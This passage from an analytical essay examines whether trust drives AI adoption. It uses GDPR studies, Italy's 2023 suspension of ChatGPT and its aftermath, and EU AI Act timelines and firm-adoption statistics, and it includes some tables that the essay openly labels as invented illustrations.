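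Asking people what privacy is worth has its own weakness, because they don't have to pay for what they choose. Before the law applied, researchers asked 143 students in Warsaw to make hypothetical choices between packages of data rights at different prices. From the answers they estimated that four of the GDPR's rights together were worth €6.50 per person a month.

Consent sometimes rose when firms asked for it in the way the GDPR requires. Johnson describes an experiment that Godinho de Matos and Adjerid ran with a large European telecommunications company. The company emailed some customers to ask for consent that met the GDPR's standard and delayed asking the others. The share of customers it could send marketing to rose among those it asked, as did its revenue from them. A firm can therefore still reach its customers under a strict consent rule. But the experiment compared customers who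 had received a request with customers who had not yet received one, so it doesn't show that the law made anyone more trusting. In another experiment, persuasive wording raised the share who agreed, which suggests that consent can reflect the wording of the request as well as confidence in the firm.

*Trust and cooperative behavior* (Bauer, Keusch and Kreuter, 2019) measured both people's trust in data collectors and their decisions about sharing data, which is the kind of behaviour the GDPR was meant to encourage. People who expected a data collector to behave well were no more likely to share. Laboratory studies of automation, by contrast, find a small average correlation between trust and reliance.

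### From data protection to AI

The GDPR governs what firms do with personal data, not whether their products work, so a chatbot can comply with it and still give wrong answers. People can catch some of those errors themselves, but they almost never see what happens to their data. Experience may therefore change trust in AI more than it changed trust in data collectors.

Privacy can still decide whether some people use AI, and about a third of British adults named it as a barrier. In the earlier example of good and bad AI systems, a system picked at random had a price of 10 but was worth only 4 to a buyer, because a bad one would lose her 60 through errors and damage. Suppose 15 of that 60 came from misuse of her data. A law that ended the misuse would raise the value of a random pick to 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 45 = 13, and she would buy if she knew about the law and believed that firms obeyed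 it. The German survey suggests that many people would not meet both conditions.

The measurement problems apply more directly to AI. The estimated effect on website visits was twice as large over the first 18 months as over the first three, so an early study of an AI law could miss much of its effect. Like cookie data, a collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to share leaves out everyone who refused, and those people may be the most distrustful. The GDPR also applies to chatbots that process personal data, and Italy's data protection authority used it to act against ChatGPT in 2023.

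## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the country's data protection authority publicly accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR. OpenAI changed the product, and the regulator allowed it back. The case could be a good test of whether trust leads to adoption, because if official assurance creates demand, Italians should have taken up ChatGPT faster after its return than people in similar countries. However, the main studies of the case cover the weeks when ChatGPT was unavailable.

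### The order and the conditions for return

On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT leaked data about users' conversations and subscribers' payments, as the news agency AGI reported in *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an inquiry after reading press reports of the leak, according to its later decision to fine OpenAI, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and it announced the order the next day. OpenAI then blocked Italian users, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

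The Garante's main objection was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. It also accused the company of failing to check users' ages.

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April, and six days later the regulator set nine conditions, which appear in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April to get the suspension lifted:

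- publish a notice explaining how it trains its models on personal data
- let people object to the use of data about them that it had obtained from others
- let people correct false personal data in ChatGPT's output, or have the data erased if correction was impossible
- show users the privacy notice before they sign up or return
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data
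- let users object to training on their own data, if it claimed a legitimate interest in such training
- ask users in Italy their age and turn away minors

The other two conditions required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and to submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI made its privacy policy more visible and gave EU users a form to object to the use of their data in training, according to Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023).

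Of the conditions, only the rule on false personal data concerned whether ChatGPT's answers were right. In the Ipsos survey, Britons named distrust of AI content as a barrier more often than privacy. If Italians felt similarly, even fully reassuring them about their data would not have addressed their more common concern, which was whether they could trust the content.

### A fine that a court annulled

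In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. It alleged that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had told people too little about how it used their data and had no system for checking users' ages. It also alleged that the company had not carried out the media campaign ordered in April 2023. OpenAI contested all of this in court.

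The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's ordinary court, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante had lacked the power to make it. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that base is. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had begun proceedings to impose a penalty. The court held that the case should then have passed to Ireland. It did not examine whether OpenAI had committed the alleged violations.

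A legal commentary, *Establish, Then Escape?*, finds the court's reasoning on this point unpersuasive. The Cross-Border Data Forum reported in March 2026 that the Garante had not decided whether to appeal. It also argued that the suspension had worked even without a lasting fine, because OpenAI changed its product within weeks.

### Programmers' output

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied the suspension using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, using difference-in-differences, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the suspension and then recovered.

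That figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, and only users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day was about 2.4%, and it fell by 1.2 percentage points. The sample contained about 960 such users in Italy, so about 12 fewer than expected published a release each day, with a margin of error from about 2 to 21. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and neither did any measure among users who listed no organisation.

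A later version of the paper replaced this result. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days on each side of the block. They found no clear effect on Italian programmers' total output or its quality, although Italians resolved fewer of the bugs and requests listed on their projects.

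Less experienced programmers seem to have done better without ChatGPT. People who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10% more likely than expected to record any output on a given day during the first two working days of the block, and the effect then shrank. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these programmers proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no similar pattern in the week before the block or in the week before Easter 2022, which makes a seasonal explanation less likely. But the year someone joined GitHub is only a rough guide to experience.

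One possible explanation is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 often produced faulty code, which beginners struggled to notice and repair. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. They suggest the improvement may have faded because beginners went back to using ChatGPT, which was easier than learning to solve the problem themselves. If so, these programmers wanted a tool that was making their work worse, and their demand for it reflected overreliance. The researchers can't rule out that ChatGPT had simply been a distraction.

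The study couldn't identify which programmers used ChatGPT, so the lack of an overall effect doesn't rule out an effect on those who did. Suppose 10% of the Italian programmers lost access, and each became 5 percentage points less likely to record output on a given day. The average for all Italian programmers would fall by only half a point, which is within the study's margin of error of about one and a half points either way. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the order did not affect.

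### Getting round the block

Some Italians looked for ways to keep using ChatGPT. The simplest was a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a computer appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, searches were 52 points above that estimate on Google's scale of 0 to 100, and they averaged 21 points above it over the week. Google adjusts this scale to each country's own searches, so these figures don't measure the share of Italians who looked for a VPN.

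People who search for a VPN may not use one, so the researchers also examined Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The number of Italians connecting through Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to block, was about 10% higher than expected that week. The number using its ordinary entry points hardly changed. These records are closer to a measure of behaviour than searches are, but they don't show whether anyone then opened ChatGPT.

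The data on VPN searches also cover everyone in Italy who was online, as *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the suspension and software developers, points out. This makes it hard to correct the results on programmers, because nobody knows what share of them got around the block. If losing ChatGPT cut a group's output by 10% and 40% of the group got around the block, researchers would measure a fall of only 6%. *Beyond Code* tried to limit the problem by studying only the first week.

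The rise in searches suggests that some people still wanted to use ChatGPT after hearing the regulator's warning that it was handling personal data unlawfully. They may have trusted OpenAI more than the Garante did, cared little about their data, or distrusted the company but found its product too useful to give up. The records can't distinguish these motives because they contain no measure of trust.

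We also can't use VPN searches to learn about people who avoided ChatGPT because they distrusted it, the group that matters most to the trust premise. Suppose that, of 100 Italians, 10 used ChatGPT before the block, 15 stayed away because they distrusted it and 75 had no interest in it. If 6 of the 10 users looked for a VPN, demand among users was strong. The 15 distrustful people had no reason to look for one, and they would have behaved the same way whether a promise of better privacy would later have persuaded all of them or none.

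### Share prices and financial analysts

Investors seem to have thought the suspension would hurt Italian business. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied the shares of Italian firms whose work generative AI was most likely to affect, such as providers of professional and technical services. During the suspension, these shares returned about 8.7% less than those of similar firms, according to WashU's *How Italy's ChatGPT ban hurt businesses, economy*. The comparison firms were from elsewhere in Europe, according to a summary by the investment company Mirova.

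Losing ChatGPT for four weeks can't explain a fall of that size. If a firm worth 15 times its annual profit earned nothing for four weeks, it would lose about one thirteenth of a year's profit, or roughly 0.5% of its value. The result is better evidence of investors' fears than of firms' actual losses, because investors did not know that the suspension would be so short and may have feared a long ban or stricter regulation of AI in Italy. Other news may also have affected these industries in the same weeks.

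The findings on financial analysts are better evidence about use. Analysts based in Italy issued fewer profit forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian firms. In a later version of their paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues ran analysts' writing through software that detects AI-generated text and found that those in Italy used AI less during the suspension. Such software makes mistakes, but mistakes alone would produce this pattern only if they differed between Italian and foreign analysts.

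So the block kept some professionals from using AI, even though a VPN could bypass it. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices. The drop also implies that some analysts had been using AI for work within four months of ChatGPT's launch, before any regulator had vouched for it.

### Whether reassurance raised demand

These results don't show whether the April 2023 changes brought ChatGPT new users. Kreitmeir and Raschky's records end in the second week of April, before the service came back. Neither they nor Bertomeu and colleagues surveyed trust.

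A rise in Italian use after 28 April would not show that the assurance increased use, because ChatGPT became available again the same day. A comparison with Spain or France would help, but OpenAI offered its new objection form throughout the EU, so users there gained some of the same protection. The comparison would mainly test the effects of the age check, the publicity and the regulator's involvement, which were specific to Italy.

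Italians also received mixed assurance. When ChatGPT returned, the Garante welcomed the changes but still wanted age verification and an information campaign, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. It also continued its inquiry. The campaign was meant to tell people that OpenAI had probably collected their data, which might have worried as many as it reassured. Twenty months later, the regulator announced that it had fined OpenAI.

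Separating reassurance from publicity would take a survey that asked people before the suspension why they did not use ChatGPT, and then asked the same people again some months after its return. These invented results show how it could work:

| Non-users in March 2023 who had started by September | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Had named privacy as a barrier | 9% | 5% |
| Had not named privacy | 12% | 10% |

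Among people without privacy worries, Italians were 2 percentage points more likely than Spaniards to start using ChatGPT, perhaps because the suspension had publicized it. Among people with such worries, the gap was 4 points. If publicity affected both groups equally, reassurance would account for the other 2 points. Each country's total use could not be used to separate these effects, because it combines the two groups.

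Even a clear result from such a survey would apply only loosely to permanent safety rules. The suspension cut off access to a product people were already using, and the product returned within a month with a form and an age check added. A permanent rule usually leaves the product available, and people have years to find out whether companies obey it.

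## The EU AI Act: adoption before and after the first obligations

The EU AI Act reflects the premise that trust increases adoption. One of its aims is to promote "the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI", alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The share of European firms using AI was already rising before the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and it has risen quickly since. But most of the duties meant to make AI more trustworthy have not yet begun to apply.

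### Which duties apply

The Act bans a few practices and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. These duties start in stages. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone several of them.

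| Duty | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, and AI literacy for staff | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
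| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one official test environment for AI in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

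The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. It delayed them partly because companies had no agreed technical standards to follow. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timetable the European Parliament keeps up to date. Many countries were also late in setting up their regulators.

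In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission expected public confidence to come above all from the rules for high-risk systems, none of which apply yet. Even after the December 2027 deadline, a company can keep selling a type of high-risk system that was lawfully on the market before then, as long as it does not significantly change the design, so the effect of the rules may build slowly.

The EU also softened a duty that already applied. Companies now have to take measures that help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough. The EU said the delays had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". That doesn't contradict the trust premise, because a rule can reassure buyers and still burden companies by more than the reassurance is worth.

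### Adoption by firms

Eurostat surveys firms with at least ten employees in the first quarter of the year. Its EU figures, as given in The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025), can be set beside the Act's progress:

| Survey year | EU firms using AI | Stage of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.7% | Commission about to propose it |
| 2023 | 8.1% | Under negotiation |
| 2024 | 13.5% | Not yet in force |
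| 2025 | 20.0% | First bans began during the survey period |

Nearly all of this growth therefore came before the Act's first obligations applied. Growth was slow between 2021 and 2023, when the Commission's proposal was already public, so there is little sign that firms responded to the law in advance.

Some national figures for 2026 are already available. In Germany, the share of enterprises using AI rose from 26% to 37% (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). In Finland, it rose by 17 percentage points to 55% (Statistics Finland, *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026*, 2026). In Latvia, it rose by 6.3 percentage points to 18.5% (Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana*, 2026).

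Each country's share grew by 42% to 52% of its previous level. The EU's share had grown by 48% in the year to early 2025, so adoption in these three countries grew at about the same pace as in the EU before the first obligations. Three countries can't represent the whole EU, but their figures show no obvious jump or slump in adoption.

Adoption also varies widely between countries under the same law. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 5.2% of Romanian firms, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Individuals' use of generative AI is higher in Denmark than in Romania too, but the gap is smaller.

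### How the question changes the answer

These figures are difficult to compare with American ones. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 7% of American firms and 4% of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services in early 2025. The American 7% is not comparable with Eurostat's 20%, which covers AI used for any business purpose, including marketing and accounting.

In November 2025, the US Census Bureau broadened its question to ask whether a firm used AI in "any of its business functions", and 17% of American firms reported using it. Among firms with at least ten employees, the share was 19%, almost the same as Eurostat's figure from early that year. But the Census Bureau asks one general question about the past two weeks, whereas Eurostat lists eight technologies and asks whether the firm uses any of them. A list reminds people of uses they might not have thought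 of as AI. When the Census Bureau listed 18 technologies in an earlier supplement, 8.8% of firms reported using AI in production, compared with 5.0% under its usual question, though the supplement also covered six months instead of two weeks.

Bick and colleagues therefore estimated what Eurostat's method would have found in the United States. Across Europe, countries where more firms use AI in production also have more firms using it for any purpose. They applied that relationship to the American figure of 7% and got 34%, or 30% without the smallest firms. Depending on the method, American firms were either level with EU firms in AI use in 2025 or well ahead of them.

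Other surveys give much higher figures. A Eurobarometer survey found that 42% of small and mid-sized European companies used AI or algorithmic management, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI*. "Algorithmic management" may include software that Eurostat would not count. Bick and colleagues cite a survey of senior executives in which 65% of German firms used AI, compared with Eurostat's 26%. The executives were first asked about their own use of AI, which may have led some to report that as their firm's use.

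Some of the rise from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025 may also come from a change in the survey's wording. In 2025, Eurostat added AI that generates pictures, video or sound to its list of AI types, and this became the second most common type. A firm that used only an image generator in both years would have counted as a non-user in 2024 and a user in 2025. However, these tools also improved greatly between the two surveys, which may have led more firms to adopt them.

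### Europe, Britain and the United States

Bick and colleagues avoided most of these problems by asking workers in seven countries the same question, whether they used generative AI for their job. In early 2026, 43% of American workers did, compared with an average of 32% in six European countries. The highest European figure was in Britain (36%), which has no general AI law, and the lowest was in Italy (26%), where the Act applies.

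That ranking does not show that the Act holds adoption back, because the countries differ in many other ways. After adjusting for workers' age, sex, education, occupation, industry and workplace size, Bick and colleagues found that Sweden, which is under the Act, would have had nearly the same rate as the United States, and Britain would have fallen further behind. Adoption is also low in some countries outside the EU. Fewer than 10% of Turkish firms used AI for any purpose in 2025, and fewer than 1% of Serbian firms used it in production. Richer countries generally had higher rates, and the European Investment Bank's survey of firms shows a similar pattern for the analysis of large datasets.

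In the worker surveys, AI use rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States between May–June 2025 and January–February 2026, but by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect during this period, in August 2025. With about 5,000 respondents per country in the first round and 3,000 in the second, the difference between the US increase and that of any one of these countries has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance could explain much of it. The United States was also already ahead before the rules took effect.

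The German results also depend on whether researchers survey workers or firms. Use among workers barely grew between those two rounds, while the share of firms using AI rose by 11 percentage points in the year to 2026. Both can be true, because a firm counts as a user if a single department adopts one tool. But the two figures could lead people to opposite conclusions about the Act.

### Why firms and workers hold back

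In Germany's official survey for 2024, firms that had considered AI but did not use it most often cited a lack of knowledge, followed by unclear legal consequences and then data protection. The legal uncertainty could support arguments for or against regulation. A clear law would remove it, as the Commission hoped, but a new law with missing standards and changing deadlines may add to it. Researchers would have to ask firms what they were unsure about to find out which has happened.

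In Bick and colleagues' data, employer encouragement was the strongest predictor of whether workers used AI. Among workers who received neither AI tools nor training from their employer, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if it didn't. Differences in encouragement statistically accounted for 80% of the average gap in AI use between Europe and the United States. In five of the six European countries, encouragement and the characteristics of workers and firms together accounted for more than 95% of the gap with the United States.

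This suggests that surveys of public trust miss an important decision, which is whether a manager encourages staff to use AI. Regulation and trust can still matter, since a manager who distrusts AI or fears a fine is less likely to encourage it. Encouragement may also follow use, for example when a firm endorses a tool that half its staff have already adopted.

Training did not predict use once Bick and colleagues controlled for encouragement and the provision of tools. If this means that training itself has little effect on use, the Act's literacy duty would add few users, although training could still help existing users recognise wrong answers.

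*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), written for Eurochambres, an association of chambers of commerce, shows small firms lagging in AI adoption in every country it examines. Regulation often burdens small firms more, but they also lag where the Act doesn't directly apply. In Bick and colleagues' American sample, 26% of workers in workplaces with fewer than ten employees used AI, compared with 53% in those with more than 250.

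If the Act did raise adoption, the economy might gain. Colajanni found that higher adoption goes with higher labour productivity. Bick and colleagues compared industries across Europe and found that where 10 percentage points more firms used AI, productivity grew by roughly 2 to 5 points more over the years to 2024. They found no clear link for 2015 to 2019, before generative AI, which makes it less likely that these industries had always grown faster. But good management could still explain part of the result. In Britain in 2023, 20% of firms in the best-managed tenth used AI, compared with 2% in the worst-managed tenth, and well-managed firms may also raise their productivity in many other ways.

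### Late and missing products

People cannot adopt a product that its maker keeps out of their country, however much they trust it. In June 2024 Apple announced that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence AI features from the EU, blaming the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones in spring 2025. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-capable model in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Meta's main difficulty was with using Europeans' data for training, which the GDPR governs.

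Both announcements came before the AI Act entered into force, so they are better evidence about the EU's other digital laws than about the Act. The explanations in them are also the companies' own, and a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to blame a delay on regulation rather than unfinished work.

Europe often received new technologies late before the Act existed. Demirer (2026), in *Discussion of “Mind the Gap”*, notes that American shops adopted barcodes and scanners four to six years before European shops, and that video streaming reached Europe five years after its American launch in 2007. The main chatbots, however, are available in both places at similar prices, and their basic versions are free. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe. Delays may limit which features Europeans use, but they can't explain why so many use no chatbot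 at all.

### When disclosure lowers trust

The German study of the GDPR found that rules don't necessarily raise trust, and Erlei and colleagues found that accuracy labels don't necessarily increase use. Disclosure can even reduce trust. In the 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), people trusted others less if they disclosed using AI in their work, mainly because the use of AI seemed less legitimate. The experiments had more than 5,000 participants in all, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

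Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less however they worded the disclosure, whether it was voluntary or mandatory, and even when others already knew about the AI use. The loss of trust was smaller, but did not disappear, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. People were trusted even less when someone else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves.

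These results matter for adoption because a person may avoid AI to protect her reputation, even if she trusts the tool completely. Suppose a consultant loses 10 points of a client's trust if she discloses that she used AI, and 25 if the client finds out some other way. If she cares only about keeping the client's trust, she does better to hide her AI use as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%. Machine-readable marks could raise the chance above that, and she would then do better to disclose her use or stop using AI for that client.

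But the Act's transparency duties mostly require companies to reveal that a chatbot is a machine or that a video is a deepfake. They don't oblige every employee to tell colleagues that AI helped with a report. The closest requirement covers AI-written text on matters of public interest, which publishers must label unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments on this kind of label, from the 2022 paper *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*.

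Lower trust may be the right result when such a label is on a fabricated video that someone would otherwise believe. But a label that makes readers doubt an accurate article reduces justified trust. To judge a disclosure rule, researchers would have to measure belief in true and false content separately, as the experiments with planted chatbot errors did for right and wrong answers.

A general duty to disclose AI use could also have a benefit that experiments on individual disclosures can't detect. If people knew that nearly all AI-generated videos were labeled, they would have more reason to believe unlabeled ones. The effects of disclosure may also change as AI becomes more common. Schilke and Reimann wrote in an article published by the University of Arizona that it is unclear whether the penalty for disclosure will fade.

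### What rising adoption can and cannot show

AI models became much more capable between the 2023 and 2025 surveys, which gave firms a reason to adopt them whatever the law required. The share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5% to 20% in the year to 2025. If better models alone would have raised it to 17%, the Act, or the prospect of it, added 3 points. If they would have raised it to 23%, the Act reduced adoption by 3 points. The observed rise is consistent with either effect. Eurostat doesn't measure trust in the same survey, so its data can't show whether trust affected adoption.

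A difference-in-differences study would need a comparison group, but no part of the EU is exempt from the Act. Britain and the United States are imperfect comparison groups because, according to the law firm Cooley, the Act also binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU or whose systems' output is used there. As with the GDPR, those companies may change their products for everyone. Bick and colleagues' study is detailed but doesn't estimate the Act's effect.

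The high-risk rules offer a better opportunity, because from December 2027 they will cover some uses of AI and not others. Recruitment software will fall under them, while most marketing software will not. Researchers could then compare the two uses inside and outside the EU. These figures are invented:

| Firms using AI for | EU before | EU after | Britain before | Britain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
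| Hiring | 10% | 16% | 12% | 17% |
| Marketing | 30% | 36% | 33% | 41% |

In marketing, EU adoption grew by 2 points less than British adoption, which suggests that some factor unrelated to the high-risk rules was slowing the EU down. In hiring, EU adoption grew by 1 point more than British adoption. If this factor slowed both uses equally, the rules added 3 points to EU adoption in hiring, a gain that a comparison of total adoption would not have shown.

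A second comparison is possible because hiring tools come under the rules eight months before AI in medical devices, so an effect of the rules should appear first in hiring. In both comparisons, companies might rush systems onto the market before the deadline to qualify for the exemption for existing designs. Researchers would therefore need to start measuring well before December 2027 and continue for several years.

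Some of the necessary data do not exist yet. The US Census Bureau asked firms separately about AI in human resources in a supplement that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Eurostat's list of business functions includes marketing but has no separate entry for hiring, so Eurostat would have to add one before the rules begin.

Even a clear rise in the use of AI hiring tools would not prove that trust caused it. Firms might buy more of them because the rules had settled who is liable for a discriminatory decision, without trusting the software more. To separate trust from legal certainty, researchers would have to ask managers in the same survey, before and after the deadline, how accurate and fair they expect the tools to be and how sure they are of their legal position. Job applicants' trust would need a separate survey, since applicants rarely choose whether an employer uses AI to assess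 them.
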